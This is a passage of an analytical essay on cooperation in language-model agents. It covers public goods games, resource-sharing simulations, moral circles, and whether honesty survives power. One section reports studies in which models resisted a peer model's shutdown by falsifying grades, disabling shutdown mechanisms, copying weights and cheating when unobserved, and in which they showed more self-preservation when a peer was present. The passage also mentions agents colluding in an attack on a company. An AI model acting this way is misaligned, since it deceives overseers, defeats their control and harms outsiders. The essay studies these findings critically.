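All these models are now long outdated. Cooperation dropped sharply in two of the families, but Claude hardly changed, and DeepSeek-V3 was already uncooperative without extended reasoning. The Claude comparison is one of the fairest because it uses the same model with a setting switched on, whereas GPT-4o and o1 may differ in other ways that affect how they play. Testing GPT-4o with the 15 steps is just as clean a comparison, and there cooperation fell. Reasoning can therefore make a model much less cooperative, but it doesn't always do so.

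In a separate test, the models could give up points to punish a player who had taken points from somebody else. GPT-4o did so in 98 percent of trials and o1 in 59 percent. Li and Shirado conclude that o1 withdraws from helping, whether by giving or by enforcing a norm, but doesn't attack anyone. Punishment results were mixed in the DeepSeek and Claude families.

These single-round choices are hard to call mistakes. Nobody told the models what to aim for, and a player who wants points and will never meet the others again should keep the 100. The case against o1 is stronger in the repeated version, where the same four players met for ten rounds. They knew what everyone had done in the previous round but not how many rounds there would be. Groups of four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 players. These totals seem to count only what cooperation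 added, since each contribution creates 100 extra points and the maximum of 40 contributions would create 4,000. If so, the o1 groups missed more than 80 percent of the available gain.

In mixed groups, the two models influenced each other. o1 cooperated more than it did in groups made up only of o1, while GPT-4o gradually stopped cooperating. Groups with two of each began with 57.5 percent cooperation and ended below 50. Within these groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions. Comparing players within one group would therefore make o1 look like the better agent, even though groups with more o1 players earned less.

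Li and Shirado present their result as a parallel to human behaviour, though they acknowledge that others dispute the human finding. The parallel is weak, because making GPT-4o reason lowered its cooperation by 63 points, while making people reflect lowers theirs by perhaps one. Language models probably didn't pick up the drop by imitating how people change their minds when they reflect.

### Groups that can reward and punish

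People sustain cooperation partly by punishing free riders, but the models in Li and Shirado's repeated game could not punish each other. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a game that allowed punishment. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent first chose between two groups, only one of which allowed sanctions, and then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The experimenters multiplied each group's pot by 1.6 and shared it among that group's members.

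Agents in the group with sanctions also had 20 tokens to spend on rewarding or punishing one another. A reward cost one token and gave the recipient one, so the group's total stayed the same. A punishment cost one token and took three from its target, so the total fell by four. Every agent would get 52 tokens a round if all cooperated fully without punishment, and 40 if all free rode.

| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Contributed 5 or less | Average payoff per round |
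|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

The top four rows are ordinary models and the rest are reasoning models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues stress, correctly, that the ordinary models contributed more. The o1-mini groups started to cooperate, but their contributions then fell to nothing, much like those of people in games without punishment. But the three rows for o3-mini don't fit the paper's title. When this model reasoned more, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens, while its payoff fell. At the highest setting, agents ended with less than the 40 tokens they would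 have had if nobody had contributed or punished. That setting and o1-preview were each run only once because of the cost, so this may be chance. If it isn't, erratic play and expensive punishment hurt the agents at that setting more than selfishness did.

Payoffs also divide the models less neatly than contributions do. GPT-4o-mini contributed far more than o1-preview and earned slightly less.

For comparison, people in a 2006 experiment with a similar design contributed 18.3 tokens on average, and by the end 93 percent of them had chosen the group with sanctions. They punished more often than they rewarded. Every language model did the reverse, and GPT-4o didn't punish at all. Relying on rewards has little downside while everyone cooperates, but these groups contained only copies of one model, and nobody tested them against a determined free rider.

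In explaining its choice to join the group without sanctions, o1-mini correctly wrote that nothing there enforced cooperation and that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. Llama contributed everything and wrote that this would increase the project's earnings and therefore its own. That is wrong, because a token in a pot shared by seven returns less than a quarter of a token to whoever contributed it. Llama also wrote that a large contribution might earn it rewards from the others, which is a better argument. Still, some of the cooperation of ordinary models may come from failing to work out which choice maximises their own payoff. Researchers who study people have the same worry, since a participant who mistakenly thinks that contributing maximises his own payoff will look generous however long he deliberates.

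If that is the explanation, their cooperation is fragile. A developer can't keep a model cooperative by keeping it bad at arithmetic.

### Five agents and a lake

Some kinds of reasoning have made language models cooperate more. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a resource. In one scenario, the resource is a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents decide how much to catch, and the remaining stock then doubles, up to that limit. They can talk to one another between catches. If the stock falls too low, the fish die out and everyone's income ends.

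If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 remain and the lake is full again the next month. If each takes 12, a fifth more than the lake can sustain, 40 remain and grow to 80. After another month at the same rate, 20 remain and grow to 40. In the third month, the agents try to take 60 and empty the lake.

Most of the models that Piatti and colleagues tested destroyed the shared resource. Even the best model kept it going for the full 12 months in fewer than 54 percent of its runs. The researchers then added a sentence, based on universalization, telling each agent that if everybody caught more than a certain amount, there would be fewer fish the next month. With this sentence, the resource lasted about four months longer on average.

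That gain was measured in 2024 models, so its size is weak evidence about current ones. The prompt included a sentence that directed the agents to think about everyone, but the sentence also gave them the safe catch, which weaker models had trouble calculating. An agent that cared only about its own income could use that number too, because it would earn nothing once the lake was dead. The gain could therefore have come from considering others or from knowing the safe catch. Giving the agents the safe catch without mentioning what everyone else might do would separate the two explanations.

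### An agent that reads its partner's motives

Max Kleiman-Weiner, who also worked on GovSim, built a simulated agent that reasons about other people's motives instead. He and his colleagues describe it in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (2025) and call it the Bayesian Reciprocator. It values a partner's payoff, but only as far as it believes that the partner values others in the same way. With a single partner, and in simplified form, it tries to maximise

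$$V = r_{\text{self}} + b\, r_{\text{other}},$$

where $r_{\text{self}}$ and $r_{\text{other}}$ are the two payoffs and $b$ is the probability it gives to the partner being a reciprocator too. After seeing the partner do $a$, it revises that probability by Bayes' rule, which inverse planning also uses:

$$b' = \frac{b\,P(a \mid \text{reciprocator})}{b\,P(a \mid \text{reciprocator}) + (1-b)\,P(a \mid \text{selfish})}.$$

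As an invented example, suppose that helping takes 1 point from the agent and gives its partner 3, and that a reciprocator helps 90 percent of the time and a selfish partner 10 percent. Let $b$ be the agent's estimate of the probability that its partner is a reciprocator. The agent helps when $3b$ is greater than 1, which means $b$ is above one third. It starts with $b$ at 0.5 when it meets a stranger, so it helps. If the stranger doesn't help in return, $b$ drops to 0.1 and the agent stops helping.

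When a partner helps twice, $b$ rises to 0.9 and then to about 0.99. One refusal lowers it only to 0.9, so the agent keeps helping. Tit-for-tat would copy the refusal at once, and two players using it could keep punishing each other after a single mistake.

The agent can also take circumstances into account. If the partner would have lost 10 points by helping, a reciprocator would have refused too, so the refusal isn't evidence of selfishness and $b$ doesn't change. Tit-for-tat depends only on whether the partner refused. The difference matters outside the laboratory, where people rarely face the same choice twice.

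Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues ran evolutionary tournaments in which strategies that earned more became more common. The Bayesian Reciprocator beat simpler strategies such as tit-for-tat and sustained cooperation in more kinds of games and at higher error rates. It could also cooperate with partners it would never meet again, as long as others could observe both players' behavior.

A partner can exploit the simplified version above by alternating between helping and refusing. Each act cancels the effect of the one before, so $b$ stays between 0.9 and 0.99 forever, and the partner receives help every round while giving it only every other round. An agent that considered more than two types of partner could learn to recognise this one. The agent's programmers also gave it its concern for others, as in Yoshida and Man's simulations.

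### Three ways to think about one choice

These results don't look contradictory if "reasoning" covers more than one activity. In Li and Shirado's game, for example, an agent might think carefully about whether to contribute its 100 points.

Suppose an AI is one of four players who each have 100 points to keep or contribute, and contributions are doubled and split equally among all four. If the AI considers only its own payoff, it keeps its points, because contributing them returns only 50 whatever the others do. It could also consider the other players' motives. Contributing would lose it 50 points and give 50 to each of the other three, so a Bayesian Reciprocator would contribute if its three values of $b$, the weights it gives to the others' payoffs, added up to more than 1. If the AI instead asks what would happen if everyone did the same, it contributes, because everyone ends with 200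 points if all contribute and 100 if nobody does.

Each calculation is correct, and more computing power wouldn't make their results agree. An instruction to think harder doesn't determine which one the model will perform. In Li and Shirado's example of GPT-4o's reasoning, the model clarified the objective, analysed cooperating, analysed defecting, compared the outcomes, and dealt with uncertainty by securing its self-interest. It never considered what the other players were like or what would happen if they all reasoned this way.

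To explain why reasoning models tend towards the first calculation, Li and Shirado suggest that human feedback trained the models to give generous first answers, while the techniques for longer reasoning go back to programs that play poker, where one player can win only what another loses. The poker connection seems remote. A simpler guess is that developers train reasoning models largely on problems with one correct answer, so a model that recognises a public goods game may give the textbook answer, which is to contribute nothing. Claude's results suggest that this isn't inevitable, though they don't show why Claude differed.

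The other two calculations can fail as well. An agent that follows a good rule may achieve nothing if others ignore it. If one fisher keeps to 10 tons while the other four take 20 each, only 10 tons remain, and the lake is fished out the next month. An agent that relies on motives can misread them. People seem to switch between all three calculations as the situation requires, and a machine would need a way to do the same.

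### From games to ordinary work

It is unclear how well such games predict what an AI agent will do in a real job. There is some reason to trust them for people, since Li and Shirado cite earlier research in which people who cooperated in one game tended to cooperate in others and behaved more prosocially outside the laboratory.

Language models don't show the same consistency. DeepSeek-V3 cooperated in 3 percent of the Prisoner's Dilemma trials, yet when Li and Shirado gave it 100 points to divide with a partner who had none, it gave away 49 on average. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' repeated game, it contributed most of its tokens, and always more than 5. GPT-4o chose to punish 98 percent of the time when a player had robbed a third party, but only 13 percent of the time when a player had let GPT-4o itself down. If a model's choice in one game is a poor predictor of its choice in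 another, it is probably also a poor predictor of how the model shares a computing budget with other agents.

Small changes in presentation also matter. o1 became somewhat more cooperative when Li and Shirado gave it more points to start with. Cone and Rand (2014), in *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas*, found that time pressure made people contribute more when the game was described as a competition, but made no difference under the standard description. But when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues varied the rules and retold the game as a story, Llama mostly kept cooperating and o1-mini mostly kept defecting.

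Another difficulty is that points are worth nothing to a language model unless its prompt or training gives it a reason to pursue them, whereas a student who keeps his $4 can spend it. The prompts in these experiments gave no goal, so the models had to infer what kind of player to be. An agent at work usually has a goal because it acts for somebody. If a company tells its purchasing agent to get the lowest price, an agent that free rides on other buyers may be following its instructions, and the company rather than the agent then faces the social dilemma.

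Real tasks also seldom come with a table of payoffs. A more useful test would give several agents ordinary work, such as repairing different parts of the same program, with a shared resource that each could quietly overuse to finish sooner. Researchers could vary how long the agents reason and whether overuse would be noticed, then compare the results with how the same models play the public goods game. If behavior in the game predicted which models overused the resource, the game would be a quick way to screen models before they work together.

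## Whom the machine would care about, and whether that would survive power

Agents could share a computing budget fairly with one another and still cheat the people they work for. Whether their cooperation benefits people depends on their moral circle, the set of beings whose welfare they take into account.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes two ways a machine could care about the wrong things. It could fail to care about people and be as indifferent to us as most of us are to bacteria. Or it could care about things that have no welfare, such as teddy bears, and spend resources on them that could have helped somebody. When people make these mistakes, he calls the first dehumanization and the second anthropomorphization.

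### Where the boundary comes from

In Byrnes's account, human concern for others develops from inborn detectors for faces, gaits, speech and soft touch. These detectors reliably lead people to care about their families but not about bacteria. People and cultures differ on the cases in between, and some people care what happens to flies.

Whom a person cares about can also change during their lifetime. Someone who thinks of bees as automatons may start caring about them after reading a blog post or noticing that his friends now do. Byrnes speculates that realistic images generally seemed alive to adults in the ancient Near East until a gradual change between roughly 1300 and 800 BC. This would explain why Mesopotamians fed and dressed their idols and took them to visit other idols.

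Byrnes would tune a machine's detectors to people and not to animals, because a machine that cared about people would treat animals as well as people want it to. He adds that people mostly want animals treated well when that requires no sacrifice. This is a big qualification, because treating animals well usually requires some sacrifice.

Detecting people may also be harder for a machine than it was for our ancestors. For most of history, anything that talked like a person was a person. A detector for human speech would now also respond to a synthetic voice, so a machine might care about a chatbot that talks to it every day but care very little about a million people it knows only as rows in a database. It could learn to think of those rows as people, but the detectors don't guarantee that it would.

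### Models that protect other models

Some language models already act as if they care about other models. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, led by the computer scientist Dawn Song, gave models office work at a fictional AI company. One model had to grade another model's work or manage the server that held the other model's weights. If it did the job properly, the company would shut the other model down, and nobody asked it to prevent the shutdown.

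All the models tried to prevent another model's shutdown at least some of the time. They raised a failing model's marks to keep it above the shutdown threshold, edited settings to disable the shutdown mechanism, or copied the model's weights to another server. Some cheated on the grading only when they thought nobody was watching. In 99.7 percent of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a model it had worked well with. Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97 percent of trials.

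Kahn counts seven models, but the abstract of *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* lists an eighth, Claude Opus 4.5. It also reports that models protected even peers they recognised as uncooperative, though less strongly. According to The Slop, a news site, Gemini 3 Flash tampered with a hostile peer's shutdown 35 percent of the time. So a peer's usefulness as an ally can't fully explain why models protect it.

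The presence of a peer also made models protect themselves more. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* found the same in a separate experiment with four models. The percentages are how often each model acted to preserve itself.

| Model and experiment | No peer mentioned | Peer present |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Song's team) | 1% | 31% |
| GPT-4o (Yang) | 1% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Yang) | 2% | 83% |

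Yang sorts the four models into three profiles: overriding the shutdown, refusing on principle, and complying fully. Protecting other models is therefore common but perhaps not universal.

#### Solidarity or a familiar story?

Song told Kahn that her team doesn't know why the models do this. The possibilities include playing a role, repeating patterns from training data, applying a lesson about avoiding harm too broadly, and a real motive to preserve other models. Fortune (2026) quotes the researchers as suggesting a general aversion to harming other agents, or perhaps "something resembling AI solidarity".

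One objection is that the prompts may have caused the behaviour. Google DeepMind researchers found that models schemed to prevent their own shutdown largely because prompts stressed the importance of the assigned goal, and that the scheming nearly disappeared without such prompts. Song replies that her prompts contained no such language. But they did tell the models about their history with the peer, and the loyal colleague who saves a friend from the boss is a familiar figure in the fiction that models learn from. Her team also ran part of the experiment in software that companies use to build real agents, where Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copied the weights. Although the scenario was still invented, this makes the result more relevant to business.

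How a model protects its peer also matters. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused such tasks openly, called the shutdown unethical and argued that the other model deserved an appeal. Falsifying a mark is much worse than objecting openly, because a manager can overrule only what they know about.

Song's team hadn't yet tested whether models would also falsify marks for a human employee about to lose a job. A model that did so for people and models alike would be dishonest, but its moral circle would include us. One that did so only for models would be more worrying. A third version of the test could threaten an ordinary spreadsheet program, to see whether the model was making the teddy-bear mistake.

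#### A taste for machine-written text

Models might also favour one another without any such motive. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), language models chose between items such as products and academic papers, presented in text written by people or by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They usually chose the machine-written versions. Those models are very old, and the preference might only be for a certain polished style. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examines the results and finds no detectable extra advantage for a model's own text. This looks more like a shared taste than loyalty, but either could put a job applicant who wrote her own letter at a disadvantage.

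### Cooperation that leaves someone out

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had cooperated with one another in an attack on an outside company.

Suppose two agents can each gain 3 units by working together on something that costs a person outside the group 10. If they count only each other, the plan is worth 6 and they go ahead. If they value each unit the person loses at $w$ times one of their own, the plan is worth

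$$6 - 10w,$$

and they drop it only when $w$ is above 0.6. More concern for each other does nothing for the person. Training agents to cooperate in games where all the players are agents could therefore make them better at ganging up on us.

The same problem affects most of the mechanisms that proponents want to copy. Nash's bargaining solution protects the parties to the bargain, and reputation protects people whose opinions matter. Human empathy is biased towards people's own group and has never reliably extended to outsiders. A disposition to cooperate is safe only if it extends to everyone the cooperation affects, including people who don't know it is happening.

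### Whether the circle could be too wide

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) that impartial compassion, which makes the circle of concern as wide as possible, could end in human extinction. He aims the argument at people who work in AI companies, not at machines. He says many of them lean towards total utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the largest sum of wellbeing, no matter whose it is.

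If AIs are sentient, they might feel more pleasure per watt than people do, and there might be many more of them. Total pleasure would then be greatest if AIs received all the resources and people received none. Hendrycks discusses a compromise from the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that reserves 0.01 percent for people, a hundred times the one-millionth share in Christiano's argument about slight kindness. But Hendrycks worries about cases where nobody can guarantee both human survival and a universe of blissful AIs. If the public voted to keep people in charge, a utilitarian employee who thought this would deprive future AIs of an enormous amount of happiness might release an AI that can take over anyway.

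Hendrycks accepts that these employees may not want people to die out. Much of his evidence is their personal and professional ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He also cites the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior to us. A proper survey would be better evidence than one person's estimate.

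The argument would also apply to a machine given the same aim. Hewson's objective adds up the rewards of every individual the machine knows of, so it would favour whoever produced the most reward per unit of resources.

#### In defence of compassion

*Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a post addressed to effective altruists, commends the essay and urges them to have an answer ready. One answer is that a moral principle isn't false just because its conclusions are unwelcome. Impartiality would also have required slave owners to free their slaves, which they wouldn't have welcomed.

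People who want compassion in AI can also say that Hendrycks is criticising something other than compassion. A doctor who feels compassion for a patient doesn't want to replace him with two happier patients. The frightening conclusion comes from treating people as containers for wellbeing and maximising the total, which a machine could do without compassion. Defenders add that when an agent cares about others, their suffering is bad for the agent too. Without that care, only practical considerations restrain it, and a very powerful AI would have the fewest of those.

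This works as a defence of compassion as people feel it. But a machine that divided resources among billions of beings would need a way to combine their interests, and the obvious way is to add them up.

Hendrycks's alternative is Eigenism, which weights each individual's care for another by how closely the two are connected. So a parent may favour her child over a stranger while still caring about the stranger. Critics object that people often feel closer to their own sex or race, so the theory might excuse a good deal of prejudice.

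It may not protect people from very happy AIs either. Suppose a unit of electricity produces 1 unit of wellbeing in people and 1,000 in AIs, and the weights multiply wellbeing. Someone who gives people a weight of 1 will favour them only if AIs get a weight below 1/1,000. If AIs later become a million times as efficient as people, their weight has to be below 1/1,000,000.

The theory also gives a different answer when an AI is the one that cares. Its closest connections may be to other AIs, so if it cared most about those closest to it, it might well put humans last. Hao and Ho's experiment gives some idea of how this might look. Models that had learned to identify with their weights mostly accepted replacement by an identical copy, but approved of replacement by an unrelated system in only 18 percent of answers. They also approved of making an extra copy of themselves in 53 percent of answers,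 compared with 15 percent for untrained models, even though the copy wouldn't improve the work.

### What power does to people

A machine that cared about the right beings might do so only while they could retaliate against it. A commenter on *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms* asked Berg whether human values hold steady only because we evolved, and still live, among many others with roughly equal power. Berg said he hadn't thought much about this, but it reminded him of games in which trusting players do badly because others exploit them. That is a danger to the weak player, but the commenter's question applies at least as much to the strong one, since tit-for-tat restrains a player only if the other side can retaliate.

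Psychologists have tested whether power makes people less considerate. In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), Adam Galinsky and colleagues had people write about a time when they had power over somebody, or when somebody had power over them. Each person then drew a capital E on their forehead. Of those who wrote about having power, 33 percent drew it so that it would look backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12 percent of the others. The *Many Labs 3* project (2016) later repeated one of the paper's experiments with a far larger sample and found no effect.

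In related work, Paul Piff and colleagues reported in 2012 that richer people behaved less ethically, but other teams later failed to reproduce some of those results. Wealth is also only a rough stand-in for power. In a 2008 experiment by Gerben van Kleef and colleagues, strangers told each other about painful experiences, and listeners who generally felt powerful responded with less distress and compassion. The finding is a correlation, so it doesn't show that power caused the difference.

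Experiments that give people real power over money are more convincing than those that ask people to remember having power. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) made some participants leaders, who could increase their own pay by reducing the group's total. Leaders with more followers and more options did this more often. People who had scored higher on honesty did it less at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power.

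Power may also attract people already inclined to abuse it. Nai and Toros (2020) found that autocrats scored higher than other leaders on psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. If selection explains most of what tyrants do, a decent person with great power might stay decent, which would be encouraging for Byrnes's approach. The evidence doesn't separate the effects of selection from those of power very well. It also comes from people whose power had limits, and the leaders in Bendahan's games held power only during the experiment.

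### Would pride outlast the chance of being caught?

Byrnes went back and forth on this for a long time. He sets out both sides as another dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist.

The pessimist first argues that if people do much of what they do to be admired, a superintelligent AI with the same motive would brainwash us into adoring it, then alter our brains so that we could adore it more. The pessimist's other example is Byrnes's own honesty. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed, because getting caught is at least slightly plausible. A superintelligent AI could find lies for which getting caught would be practically inconceivable, so nothing would stop it from telling them.

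A little arithmetic shows what the two are arguing about. Suppose a lie would gain the machine $g$, the chance of being caught is $p$, and the shame of being caught would cost it $S$. It lies when

$$g > pS.$$

If $g$ is 1 and $S$ is 100, a 2 percent chance of being caught is enough to keep it honest, and a chance of one in ten thousand isn't. If it also takes pride in honesty, lying costs it a further amount $k$ whether or not anyone finds out, so it lies when

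$$g > pS + k.$$

When $p$ falls to zero, only $k$ is left. The pessimist thinks $k$ is mostly a by-product of $pS$ and will fade with it, while the optimist thinks $k$ can survive without $pS$.

The optimist points out that people care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character. Nobody who wants to live up to a cartoon hero tries to brainwash the hero, because the hero doesn't exist. The optimist concludes that Approval Reward must produce some motives other than the desire for real approval. The pessimist mentions people who write themselves into fan fiction so that the hero can compliment them, and the optimist replies that this is very uncommon.

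The pessimist then grants that pride may work for a while, but thinks it needs regular contact with reality, including sometimes actually getting caught. In the pessimist's view, people start to behave badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others. The optimist offers as a counterexample Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for about thirty years and who the optimist thinks stayed fairly sane and humble. One leader is weak evidence, and the optimist admits that Lee didn't have absolute power. Lee's governments also detained political opponents without trial.

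The optimist's better argument comes from a closer look at Byrnes's honesty. Byrnes worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind. Yet he will happily disagree with people in public when he is confident he is right, knowing they will think less of him. If he simply feared disapproval, the public disagreement would worry him more than the lie. He seems instead to fear failing to be the honest and correct person he takes himself to be.

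This matters because a machine that only feared being caught would be dangerous, since it would wait until it had a really good plan. Byrnes concludes that some motives based on pride can withstand an extreme imbalance of power, but only in a certain kind of setup, citing his "desire-first" route to honesty. The example shows that his motive is more than fear of other people's displeasure. It doesn't show that the motive would last, because he has always lived among people who could catch him.

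### Reactions that keep learning

The pessimist has a deeper reason for thinking that pride needs real-world contact, which Byrnes calls the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". Suppose the machine learns from labels for what is honest and dishonest, and comes to feel an immediate aversion to dishonesty. The dilemma is whether that aversion should keep changing as new labels arrive.

If it does, the labels will eventually stop matching what the designers meant, as the labels for emotions might in Byrnes's design. Imagine that the labels come from people's reactions, so that lies people notice get a bad label and lies they miss don't. As the machine improves, they miss more of them. If each unnoticed lie weakens the aversion by a tenth, then after twenty of them the machine has

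$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12,$$

or about 12 percent of its original aversion. It has learned that lying is fine when nobody notices, which is what the pessimist predicted.

If the designers stop the updates, the aversion stays just as strong, but the machine's understanding of the world keeps changing. An aversion it learned from false statements might not be triggered when the machine discovers how to mislead people by choosing which true statements to show them. The aversion would then no longer cover most of what we mean by lying.

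Byrnes describes a related dilemma about values in general. If designers lock in some current values, such as opposition to torture, they prevent moral growth and build something brittle, but if they lock in nothing, they can't predict what the machine will eventually want. Similarly, fixing the moral circle today might permanently exclude beings that deserve to be in it, but leaving it open might let it grow in the way Hendrycks fears.

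For a long time, Byrnes would reject one plan because of one side of a dilemma, then reject the next because of the other side. He now thinks this was a mistake, because human societies face both dilemmas too, and would even if nobody ever built AI. If he has to choose, he leans towards letting the reactions and values keep changing, as people do. His truth-seeking AI could also delay some of the trouble by starting to think about new technologies before anyone deployed them. That helps only partly, because a machine can drastically change its view of the world just by thinking about philosophy.

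He would otherwise rely on the machine's foresight to preserve the values that matter to it, which again raises Soares's question about what a mind keeps when it reflects on itself. Timing would also matter. The machine would have to care enough about its honesty to protect it before it could lie undetected, because after that the labels would weaken that honesty.

### Clever people and much cleverer machines

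Berg is more optimistic about what happens to good motives as intelligence increases. He argues that intelligence and goals vary independently, and he finds moderate support for this in people. He says more intelligent people are no less prosocial than others, and that some studies report a weak positive correlation between intelligence and prosociality. He infers that a more intelligent system with the right prosocial processes shouldn't behave unrecognisably.

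If intelligence made people ruthless, we would expect to see some sign of it, so the finding is some evidence that it doesn't. But the differences in intelligence among people may be tiny compared with the difference between a person and a superintelligent AI. Similarly, water at sea level stays liquid between 10 and 90 degrees Celsius, so somebody who had only measured it in that range might conclude that temperature never affects whether it is liquid.

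Intelligence also brings people much less power than it might bring a machine. The cleverest person alive still depends on others for food and company, and the police can arrest her. She can't make a thousand copies of herself or rewrite her motives. If those limits help keep people decent, studies of people at every level of intelligence won't show their effect, because everyone studied lives under them.

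Berg's general principle is that an agent could combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal. This doesn't mean that a particular agent will keep its goals as it gets smarter. Even if it keeps them, it may act on them differently. For example, a sympathetic AI that becomes more capable might find a way to force far more pleasure on people than it could before.

One commenter on Berg's post took the saying that power corrupts as a hint that human social instincts aren't very stable as capability grows, and suggested using simulations to find their limits. Researchers could train an agent among equals who can catch and punish it, then strengthen it step by step until the others no longer can. If it still treated them well, the researchers could vary its drives to find out which ones that behavior depended on.
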